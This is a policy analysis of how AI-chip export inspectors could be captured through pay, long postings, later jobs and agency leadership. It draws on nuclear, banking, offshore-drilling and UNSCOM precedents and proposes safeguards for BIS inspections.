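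### What BIS officers earn

BIS does not appear to publish what its export control officers earn, but the federal pay scale allows a rough estimate. In 2026, an official in Washington at grade GS-13, a common grade for experienced federal investigators, earns about $122,000 to $158,000. Criminal investigators usually receive another 25% for being available at short notice, subject to a cap on total pay.

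Median US pay in May 2024 was about $78,000 for compliance officers and $155,000 for computer hardware engineers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nvidia reported to shareholders that its median employee received about $300,000 in fiscal 2025, including shares. These figures cover different places, years and levels of experience, so they can't show the exact pay gap for any one job. But they suggest that BIS can compete for people who understand export law but will struggle to hire server experts.

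A $50,000 annual raise would help with recruitment but would do little to prevent large bribes. Over 20 years it would add $1 million to what an officer stood to lose. If the officer had a 10% chance of getting caught, that would offset a bribe of $100,000, or about 0.02% of the $510 million order. The better reason to raise pay is to hire inspectors who can tell a working server from a dummy. Higher pay would also make a later job in industry less tempting.

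### Where the money should come from

An inspected company can pay for inspections without controlling them, provided that it can't withhold the money when it dislikes the result.

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A fee for each visit | Companies that need more inspection pay more | The agency may prefer many easy visits to a few difficult ones |
| A levy on all chip sales | Income doesn't depend on how many visits inspectors make or what they find | A few large sellers pay most of it and lobby over the rate |
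| General taxation | No company pays the inspectors | The budget may not keep up with the industry, or politicians may cut it |
| An industry pool that the regulator controls | The regulator can hire private specialists whom their clients can't dismiss | The regulator may set the fee too low or pick auditors badly |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills power plant operators by the hour for inspections. This is fair in that a badly run plant takes longer to inspect, but it gives operators a reason to complain about thorough inspectors. A flat fee for each class of site would be safer for chip inspections. Small cloud firms might need a lower rate, because a full inspection could cost them a much larger share of their income.

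The PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms, gets nearly all its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers, not from the firms it inspects. A similar levy of $50 per AI chip would add $400, or about 0.1%, to the price of an eight-chip server. Every million chips sold would raise $50 million, more than a quarter of BIS's budget for enforcing all its export controls. Nvidia would pay most of the levy, so Congress should set the rate by law instead of letting BIS negotiate it with the company each year.

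BIS currently pays its officers from general taxation. This suits investigations, which may take years and end without a penalty, and it means no company can directly threaten the agency's income. But Congress sets the budget, and the number of chips that need checking grows much faster than most federal budgets.

A pool would work best for routine private audits. The Gujarat experiment supports this part of the design, but the researchers raised the pool's money themselves, so they did not test whether factories would agree to pay into it. Chip companies might resist paying for an auditor they hadn't chosen, and BIS would probably need a new law to make them pay. American agencies must normally hand the money they collect to the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep it, and the 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge for licence applications.

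It would probably be most sensible to pay government officers from general taxation and private auditors from a pool funded by a levy. At $1,500 per person per day, eight people would cost $36,000 for the three-day check of 294 servers described earlier. Travel and equipment might add $14,000, bringing the total to $50,000. A levy on one million chips would pay for about 1,000 such visits a year. BIS would probably have more trouble finding enough qualified people than finding the money.

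## Long postings, later jobs and loyalty to the inspected firm

An inspector who would refuse any bribe may still go easy on a company after years of being posted there. Friendship, dependence on the company's engineers and hope of a later job affect an inspector's record differently, so the record can help the agency identify the cause.

| Pressure | What the inspector does | What the agency might see |
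|---|---|---|
| Social attachment | Gives familiar people the benefit of the doubt and settles problems in conversation | Fewer written findings as the years pass, then a jump when a stranger takes over |
| Dependence on the firm for information | Examines what the firm's engineers offer and accepts explanations that are too technical to test | Findings on simple matters but few on difficult ones, even after a replacement with the same training arrives |
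| Hope of a later job | Avoids annoying a likely employer, or tries to impress employers in general | Leniency towards particular companies, especially when they are hiring, or unusually thorough work |

Suppose a packaging plant reports that a faulty machine spoiled 1,000 dies and that staff have already crushed them. An inspector who has known the plant manager for six years may not ask for proof. An inspector who depends on the plant's engineers may ask for proof but accept a fault log they can't interpret. An inspector who hopes for a job at the plant may see that the log explains only 200 of the dies but leave this out of the report.

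Findings may fall because the inspector has been captured or because the company has fixed its problems. To tell the difference, the agency can order a back-check by someone new to the site. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied American medical device factories and found that inspection results became less useful for predicting product recalls when the same inspector kept returning to the same plant.

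### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the closest model for resident inspectors at a chip factory. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, counted 119 resident inspectors at 57 sites in 2024. The NRC normally posts two to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. The owner has to give them an office, for which the regulations reproduced by FindLaw suggest 250 square feet, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment.

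Congress worried early on that resident inspectors would lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff. The NRC (1999) said it responded by limiting the length of postings, tightening its code of conduct and requiring at least two residents at every operating site.

The NRC has since relaxed its limit on postings twice, mainly because of money and recruitment. In the 1980s it planned to move residents at least every five years, but GAO found that it had not yet forced anyone to go. A move would have cost a resident $7,700 on average beyond the government's allowance, and the NRC feared resignations. GAO preferred to encourage moves and use other safeguards. The NRC (1997) reported that residents' average experience had fallen and that the rate at which they left had risen four years in a row. The NRC (1998) then raised the maximum to seven years, citing its budget.

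In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit again, to ten years. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, says they did so because the posts were still hard to fill. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, explained when he voted for the change that residents live near the plants they inspect, so the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years. The commissioners also opened the job to physical scientists, not just engineers, and told managers to let residents work remotely for up to three years after a posting ends. Staffing has improved, but seven resident offices were still less than 90% staffed in 2025, according to Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*.

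The ten-year limit also has exceptions. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), headquarters can extend a posting, and a resident can return to a former site after at least four years elsewhere.

None of this shows that residents stay objective for ten years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency's inconsistent guidance on postings could contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. NRC staff concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, and none of the other agencies they asked was concerned about it. Most of the Energy Department's facility representatives spend their whole careers at one site, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board abolished its limit in 2022. But these agencies struggle to recruit, so they have a reason not to look for the problem. The NRC could test its residents by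 comparing what they find in their second and ninth years with what visiting inspectors find at the same plants.

As safeguards, managers must watch each inspector at work once a year, if practicable, and every resident inspector must spend at least a week a year inspecting a different site. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells managers to consider whether an inspector independently verifies what the company says, and how its staff respond to the inspector's questions. It also treats hostility towards a company as a loss of objectivity, which is sensible because an inspector who resents a company can be as unreliable as one who is friendly with its staff.

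In 2025 the NRC gave a red rating to its measure of residents' "objectivity through diverse experience". Aird attributes this to the government shutdown late that year and expects the rating to recover. That is plausible, but the safeguard fell short in the same year the commissioners decided to rely on it more.

### Shares, friends and lifts to work

Rules on shares are fairly easy to write. The NRC's *Security Ownership Restrictions* bars covered employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning securities issued by nuclear companies on an annual list. It applies to senior staff and to designated posts with regulatory duties, which include resident inspectors in the NRC's August 2026 list. An equivalent rule for chip inspectors should list Nvidia, TSMC, the server makers and the large cloud providers. It would need an exception for broad index funds, because many of these companies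 are among those funds' largest holdings.

Friendship is harder to regulate. Under the NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025), inspectors should not attend company parties that are essentially for staff, except in an official capacity, and should not normally accept lifts to work. They may eat in the cafeteria at the usual price and join an informal coffee club. They may not buy a house from the company, but they can buy one from an individual employee if it is on general sale at a fair price. They are supposed to consult the ethics handbook and ask their managers for guidance before starting a friendship with an employee.

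The NRC (2022) discouraged resident inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees. The 2025 rules explicitly allow sports events, religious activities and youth groups where inspectors and employees might meet, which is more realistic in a small town. An inspector posted to Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, would probably have neighbours who worked in the chip industry. A rule that made inspectors disclose close friendships would be easier to follow than a ban, and managers would know when somebody else should check a finding.

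### What a resident sees that a visitor misses

Like the Americans at Votkinsk, a resident inspector at a packaging plant would learn the plant's ordinary routine and could notice changes that an inspector who had arrived that morning would miss. A truck might start coming every other Sunday, a scrap bin might fill faster than usual, or a technician might stop answering questions after a new manager starts.

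Resident inspectors also have to be on site at times the firm can't predict. The NRC requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each reactor site on nights, weekends and holidays, and tells inspectors to avoid a predictable schedule. Reactor sites should go no more than three working days in a row without a qualified inspector. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) allows a gap of ten working days at certain nuclear fuel plants. That gap would be much too long at a chip factory, because one person can carry more than 1,000 good dies in a single wafer carrier.

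An inspector who is on site every day can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage took years to develop, while resident inspectors were at the plant. Inspectors knew that rust and acid deposits were clogging filters in the reactor building but did not connect them with damage to the lid. The company had reassured the NRC about its inspections of the reactor. The residents needed independent expertise to understand the signs they saw.

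Inspectors depend even more on the inspected firm when their posting doesn't match their training. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a recruit who did very well in training on one type of reactor, but the NRC promptly posted them to a plant with another type. A chip inspector trained in a data centre and posted to a packaging plant would likewise have to ask the plant's engineers what the machines were doing.

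### Fewer outsiders after the 2026 cuts

Visits by other inspectors can show whether a resident has grown lenient. In March 2026 the NRC approved a leaner inspection programme. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the agency kept eight of the residents' inspection procedures and dropped five that had found few problems, moving the most important parts of those five into other procedures.

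Every operating nuclear plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) says that their presence should reduce the number of visits by inspectors from regional offices. This saves travel, but fewer outside inspectors will see the plant while the same residents stay longer. Either change might be harmless alone, but together they make it harder to notice a resident who has become too comfortable with the plant's operator. An agency that lengthened postings at a chip factory should therefore also send more visiting inspectors.

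### Examiners inside New York's banks

Large banks also have supervisors who work with them continuously, but these supervisors mostly judge decisions, policies and risks rather than equipment. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), staff described excessive deference to the banks and a reluctance to speak up without a consensus. Some supervisors thought that avoiding confrontation would get them better information. One person said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

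Beim collected opinions from people looking back on a disaster, so we can't tell from his report how often deference changed an examination result. The report does show how attachment and dependence can reinforce each other. A supervisor who needs a bank's help to understand its business has a practical reason to stay on good terms with it.

The New York Fed hired more specialists, including the lawyer Carmen Segarra, who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Michael Silva, the senior Fed official supervising Goldman, disagreed. Segarra says that he pressed her to change her conclusion and that the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months, because she refused.

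She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on the recordings in September 2014. In one meeting, Fed staff discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that Silva considered legal but shady. One staff member worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. Similarly, a chip inspector might go easy on a factory's engineers so that they would keep explaining the factory's test records.

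The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, not for raising concerns about a bank. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The judge held that the Fed guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation, so the whistleblower law she relied on did not protect her. The courts therefore didn't settle whether she was right about Goldman or why the Fed dismissed her.

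The dispute is only one case, but it shows a weakness in using new inspectors to counter capture. A new inspector may see a problem clearly and still have to persuade a superior who has worked with the company for longer. Chip inspectors should be able to attach a dissent to a report, and nobody at the site, including the senior resident, should be able to remove the dissent.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

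Better evidence comes from American banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same banks, from 1 for the strongest to 5 for the weakest. The examiners alternated on a schedule set in advance, usually every 12 or 18 months, so a bank in trouble could not choose the more lenient one. Because both rated the same banks, the difference in their ratings cannot be explained by state examiners having healthier banks.

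Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by raising ratings more often when their turn came. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners. This suggests the difference affected banks' own financial reports as well as their ratings.

A stricter examiner isn't necessarily more accurate, but banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners. Agarwal and colleagues linked the leniency to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

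The study compares agencies, so it doesn't show what happens to one examiner over time. For chip inspections, it supports having two inspectorates with different loyalties take turns at the same site. For example, Taiwanese officials might worry more than American ones about jobs at TSMC. If the two inspectorates kept reaching different results at one factory, a third team could find out which was right.

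### When the hope of a job makes inspectors stricter

The "revolving door" is the movement of people between an agency and the industry it regulates. Hiring former inspectors can help a company obey the rules, because they know what inspectors look for. The prospect of such a job can also affect how inspectors behave before they leave the agency, though not always in the way critics expect.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On average, those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had achieved tougher results while at the agency. A law firm wants someone who knows how to win such cases, so a lawyer can impress it by winning them.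 But there were also signs of leniency where lawyers had the strongest reason to please a future employer.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people moved between regulators and banks when enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that strict rules make regulatory expertise more valuable. If banks were mainly rewarding leniency, one would expect them to hire more regulators when enforcement was weak.

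Credit rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay, provide evidence of both effects. The companies they rate often hire their analysts. In *The Job Rating Game* (2020), Elisabeth Kempf found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that analysts who went to work for a company they had rated had inflated its ratings before they left. An analyst can therefore be accurate in general and still favour one future employer.

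American patent examiners seem to behave similarly. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest when firms were recruiting.

None of these studies assigned future jobs at random, and people who leave may differ from those who stay in ways researchers can't see. Still, the results fit together reasonably well. Later jobs seem to reward skill when many employers want it, but the prospect of one seems to encourage leniency when the inspector has a particular employer in mind and can do it a favour.

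### Residents at a chip factory and a cloud provider

This difference is a problem for inspections of a chip factory, because TSMC dominates the industry in Taiwan and a resident who can read its production logs may have no better future employer nearby. The agency should therefore hire some residents from other parts of the industry, such as equipment makers, and promise them a later post at another factory or at headquarters. Residents from abroad who plan to return home would also have less reason to please TSMC, though they would need longer to learn the site and might need an interpreter.

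A cloud provider's inspector would have more choice of later jobs, because accountants, law firms, banks and rival providers all need people who can trace a company's owners. Finding a hidden Chinese parent company would show these employers that the inspector can do this. The risk that a job offer will sway an inspector is greater at a small, fast-growing cloud firm, which can offer valuable shares to someone who has just approved its customer list.

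Inspectors also depend on the company in different ways at a factory and at a cloud provider. Much of a resident factory inspector's work is counting, and records at the packaging plant and memory makers can expose a false total. That makes the job closer to nuclear inspection. An inspector of cloud customers has to judge whether an ownership chart is credible, which is more like bank supervision. This inspector should search the raw allocation logs directly instead of asking the provider's staff for a summary, and would probably learn more at the provider's head office than in a data hall.

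Agencies should also look for the traces described earlier. At a factory, they could compare how many dies each resident inspector accepts as scrap without a retest. At a cloud provider, they could compare how often each inspector closes a question about a customer after speaking only to the provider. A big difference between colleagues at similar sites would justify sending a second team, but not punishing anyone.

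### Moving inspectors every two, five or seven years

Frequent moves break up friendships between inspectors and the firm's staff, but they also waste what the inspectors have learned about the site. Suppose an inspectorate has 30 resident inspectors at a large factory, and each takes a year to learn the site well enough to work without much help from its engineers.

| Arrangement | Expertise lost | Replacements a year for 30 posts | Effect on capture |
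|---|---|---|---|
| Move every two years | Half of each posting goes on learning | 15 | Limits friendships, but inspectors depend heavily on the company's explanations |
| Move every five years | A fifth | 6 | Leaves time for friendships, but also for independent knowledge |
| Move every seven years | A seventh | 4 or 5 | Gives a lenient habit two more years to go unnoticed |
| Mixed team: five-year residents and changing visitors | A fifth for residents; visitors arrive knowing little about the site | 6, plus the visitors | Lets strangers test what the residents have come to accept |
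| Cooling-off period before joining the inspected company | None during the posting, but some good candidates may never apply | Depends on how many it deters | Makes a favour to that company less rewarding |

On the assumption that residents spend their first year learning the job, extending postings from two years to five would cut the share of time spent learning from 50% to 20%, while extending them to seven would cut it only to about 14%. This is a good argument for five years, at least where the inspectorate can find six new people a year. A longer learning period would favour longer postings. TSMC also introduces a new generation of its manufacturing process every two or three years, so even experienced residents have to keep learning, and one who stayed for two years might never see a full change.

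The inspectorate should stagger inspectors' moves so that each newcomer works beside someone who knows the site. The NRC usually allows about three months for a handover at fuel plants, and lets the successor to a resident inspector at a reactor arrive as much as a year early. But a handover also passes on attitudes. A newcomer who hears on the first day that a certain kind of discrepancy "always happens here" may never investigate it, so newcomers should spend some time with the records before meeting the outgoing resident.

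International inspectorates face this trade-off too. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years of service, and has had to rehire some former inspectors to preserve expertise. A chip inspectorate could lose less expertise by rotating inspectors between sites while keeping them on staff.

If capture can set in within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee believed, rotating inspectors on any practical schedule wouldn't prevent it. That makes a mixed team of residents and visitors the best of these arrangements. Two visitors could arrive unannounced every quarter, recount a sample and recheck a few explanations that the residents had accepted. The visitors should come from an office that doesn't supervise the residents, so they have no reason to protect a colleague's record.

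### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off rule makes an inspector wait before taking certain jobs. Under a 2004 law, a senior American bank examiner must wait one year after leaving the job before working for a bank if they were its senior examiner for at least two months of their final year. BIS set a much longer wait for ZTE's compliance coordinator, lasting until five years after the order ends.

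A rule on later jobs has to cover more than the inspected company. Otherwise, an inspector could do a packaging plant a favour and then join the chip designer that is its main customer. But barring inspectors from the whole industry would make the job unattractive to the engineers an inspectorate most needs. A reasonable compromise would be to bar them for two years from working for the inspected company, its affiliates and any company that depended on their findings, and leave the rest of the industry open. The inspectorate could pay part of a former resident inspector's salary during that time.

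*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) studied post-employment restrictions that apply to American federal officials only above a certain salary. Unusually many officials earned just under the threshold, apparently because some gave up pay to avoid limits on their later jobs. A chip inspectorate should therefore apply its own restrictions to everyone who can influence a finding, whatever their grade.

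Inspectors can also start looking for a job long before they leave. Federal law generally forbids officials to work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. A visiting inspector can follow this rule by handing one visit to a colleague, but a resident inspector has only one company to inspect and would have to leave the site. Residents may therefore not report that the company has approached them about a job. The inspectorate should promise another post to any resident who reports an approach, and then have an inspector who doesn't know the resident recheck their last few months of work.

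## Keeping the inspecting agency independent, and checking its work

An inspector who refuses bribes and job offers and reports accurately can still achieve nothing if superiors ignore the report. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) cites an anonymous former Commerce employee who says that the department's enforcement officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that directors did nothing about it. Commerce did not respond to the account. If the account is accurate, paying those officers more or moving them every five years would have made no difference.

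Leaders can undermine inspections even when the inspectors are honest. They can cut the agency's budget, give it a second mission that conflicts with inspection, take decisions away from the staff who know the case, or withhold reports from people who might act on them.

### The agency that collected oil money and policed the rigs

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and inspected the rigs for safety. It passed most of the money to the Treasury and the states, so its own budget did not rise with oil production, but the political leaders it answered to still wanted the income.

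In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A national commission concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported that Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety".

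The commission also found that MMS's funding had stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. The trade magazine ISHN quotes the commission's finding that neither the inspectors nor the senior officials had the training to oversee this kind of drilling. MMS would therefore have struggled even if it had had no interest in revenue. Some staff were also too close to the industry. In May 2010 Interior's inspector general reported that an inspector in Louisiana had checked one company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it.

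The commission blamed the companies for the blowout itself. The case shows how a second mission can weaken an agency, but it doesn't prove that a regulator whose only mission was safety would have prevented the disaster.

Interior began to split MMS within weeks. It first moved revenue collection to a separate office and put leasing and safety in different divisions of one bureau. ENR reported that the commission's chairmen thought this did not go far enough, because the divisions still answered to the same senior official. In 2011 Interior moved leasing and safety into separate bureaus. The split's effect is hard to measure, because the department tightened its drilling rules in the same period and spills on this scale are rare.

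In July 2026 the Interior Department put leasing and safety back in one agency. Its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, and that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies. The second argument is selective, since Graham had also said that "our government let it happen". The department did keep part of the 2010 reform by leaving revenue collection separate, expressly to avoid conflicts of interest. Juliette Kayyem, who directed the government's response to the spill, warned in E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that in a joint agency the push to license "starts to overwhelm".

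### BIS by the same test

BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell abroad. According to AllGov's *Bureau of Industry and Security*, the government moved export licensing and enforcement out of the department's trade promotion arm in 1987 but left them in Commerce. BIS is in much the same position as MMS's safety inspectors after the first split, with a separate office but the same boss. The conflict between promoting and controlling exports is sharper now because President Trump wants to sell many more AI chips around the world.

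BIS's budget used to be its most obvious weakness. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that BIS's funding had barely grown since 2010 while its workload rose sharply, and that its core computer systems dated from 2006. Congress has since raised the budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, mostly to hire enforcement staff, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. At least $10 million of it is for enforcing restrictions on advanced chips, Mondaq reports.

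Experienced staff are now harder to replace than funding. By spring 2026 BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled people had left in 18 months, including the bureau's main chip expert. Commerce also assigned three or four BIS agents at a time to guard Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. That is about 2% of BIS's agents, but posting them abroad instead would increase the number stationed there by a quarter or more. Commerce said the assignments were temporary and were a response to an unusually high level of threats.

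Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, also controls individual decisions much more closely than his predecessors did. Several people told Transport Topics that he can review and block nearly every licence. The courts and Congress rarely see such decisions, so a company with access to Kessler has an advantage that is hard for outsiders to detect.

Nvidia lobbies hard and has access to BIS's leadership. Senator Jim Banks said it spent $5 million fighting his 2025 bill to give American buyers priority in buying AI chips, according to Eastland. The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs* reports that Kessler wanted to invite Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to speak at BIS's annual conference. It also says that after Nvidia's top lawyer called Kessler about Megaspeed in 2025, BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through him.

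But the chip industry as a whole has faced long delays. Its trade association complained that licences, including those for exports to allies, took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice as long as in fiscal 2023. When companies raised the delays with Kessler, he reportedly told them to call him. The problem seems to be that personal access to the agency's head counts for too much, rather than that the agency serves the whole industry.

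### How the 25% charge works

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China and that the government would take 25%. He couldn't simply tax the sales, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and BIS may not charge for licences. The administration used an import tariff instead:

1. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States for the laboratory test that BIS requires.
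2. On entry, the importer pays the tariff, which is 25% of the chips' value. President Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security.
3. BIS decides whether to license the sale, and the approved chips leave for China.

The tariff covers chips in two narrow bands of computing power and memory speed, one fitting the H200 and the other AMD's MI325X. According to Mondaq, chips for American data centres, research, repairs and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. Importers can normally reclaim most of a tariff when they re-export the goods, so the government keeps most of the money only if it denies that refund.

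In a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, call this an unconstitutional export tax in disguise. Their argument is reasonable because BIS's testing rule is the main reason these chips enter the country. The government could reply that the importer owes the money on arrival, whatever happens to the chips later. The courts do not appear to have decided the question.

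Tariffs go to the Treasury, so BIS earns nothing directly from approving a sale. MMS's history suggests this offers limited protection. Chips worth $1 billion would bring in $250 million in tariffs, more than BIS's enforcement budget in fiscal 2025, and a licensing officer who refused the sale would cost the government that sum. Eastland says Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so the temptation to approve sales for the revenue is probably small for now.

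### A conflict of interest is not proof

An official has a conflict of interest if they have a reason to favour one outcome. To show that the conflict changed a decision, an investigator needs evidence that the official would have decided differently without it.

Wyden and Neal cite a New York Times report that Commerce approved chip sales to Chinese companies with no presence at their listed addresses. Commerce may have approved the sales because it wanted tariff revenue, or because it had lost experienced staff. An investigator could compare BIS's checks on buyers of the H200 with its checks on buyers of Nvidia's weaker H20, which the tariff does not cover. If just as many H20 buyers, proportionally, had no presence at their listed addresses, the tariff would be an unlikely cause.

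The most serious allegation is that Lutnick and Kessler obstructed dozens of investigations. Four unnamed people made it in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), and said that frustrated officers took leads to the FBI. One source said there were 50 or 60 cases involving Nvidia chips, and that officials reduced the number after repeated meetings with the company's executives. Lutnick's spokesman called the claim that he interfered "completely false". The Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the Megaspeed investigation also denied that Nvidia had intervened.

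An inspector general could test this by collecting all the files and recording who closed each case, when, and what evidence was missing. If officials had closed Nvidia cases more often than equally strong cases about other companies' goods, that would be much better evidence than the timing of the meetings.

The evidence of delay is firmer than the evidence of motive. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised the Megaspeed delay on the record. But the gap began just before a trade truce with China, which could explain much of it. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* relays an Axios report that President Trump had authorised a crackdown three times in 2026 and that Lutnick stalled it. If that is right, the truce doesn't fully explain the gap.

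Representative Zoe Lofgren also wants to know whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run, influenced Commerce's decisions on Nvidia. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026) sets out her questions, but nobody has published an answer.

The administration has a case, since elected leaders are supposed to set export policy and a secretary who overrules an officer may simply disagree with the officer's decision. The White House describes BIS as "nimble and hands-on" and says officials no longer rubber-stamp licences. A person familiar with the bureau told Transport Topics that licensing fell partly because applications dropped by 15% and the government shut down for 43 days, and that many of those who left the bureau were disgruntled. According to Mangalorean, export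 enforcement chief David Peters told Congress that BIS collected about $278 million in penalties and other recoveries in fiscal 2025, well above its funding.

This is a good defence of policies the administration announced openly, such as selling H200s, but not of quietly closing a case, if that happened, because the public can't judge a policy it doesn't know about. The penalty total adds little to the defence, since a few large settlements can produce it even if smaller investigations are dropped.

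### How American intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq

An international inspectorate can be captured by one of its member states. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM did this well, overseeing the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and helping to expose a secret biological weapons programme.

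UNSCOM depended on governments to lend and pay its staff and to supply equipment and intelligence. From 1996, its inspectors listened to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. This served their mandate, but the same conversations could also reveal how President Saddam Hussein's guards protected him. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on Iraq's military. According to the Washington Post, American agencies had, without telling UNSCOM's leaders, hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that transmitted pictures from UNSCOM's cameras.

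Richard Butler, who then led UNSCOM, denied letting any country use it for spying. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, later said that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections for their own purposes, including tracking Saddam's movements. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let them return. Spying gave Iraq a much better excuse for obstructing inspections, though it can't explain all of the obstruction, which began in 1991.

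The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the agency should give them none in return.

An AI inspectorate would need similar rules from the start. An American inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre could also identify its military customers, and a Chinese inspector could do the same in Virginia. The inspectorate should pay its staff itself, let both sides examine every instrument before use, and keep raw data on its own machines. Even these rules would not stop inspectors from telling their governments what they saw.

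### Six safeguards and what they miss

| Safeguard | Capture it can detect | Capture it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Back-checks | An inspector who lied or went easy on a company | A true report that leaders ignored; sites nobody chose to visit |
| Inspector general | Dropped cases, missing records and conflicts of interest inside the agency | Pressure from a president who can dismiss the inspector general |
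| Second inspectorate with separate funding | An agency that is softer than another on the same sites | Orders from someone who controls both |
| Protected whistleblowers | Secret orders, buried reports and spying under cover of inspection | Leniency that staff have come to think is normal |
| Publication of results | A sudden fall in visits, findings or penalties | One buried case; false figures |
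| Automatic escalation | Leaders who sit on a refused visit | Visits nobody requests; dishonest passes |

In Gujarat, outsiders did the back-checks. If BIS ran its own, officials who wanted to suppress a first report could also suppress the second. The inspector general could instead repeat 75 visits a year, about 5% of BIS's recent total, and send the results to BIS and Congress at the same time. Back-checks would not have caught the spying through UNSCOM, because inspectors can count weapons correctly while someone else uses their equipment to eavesdrop.

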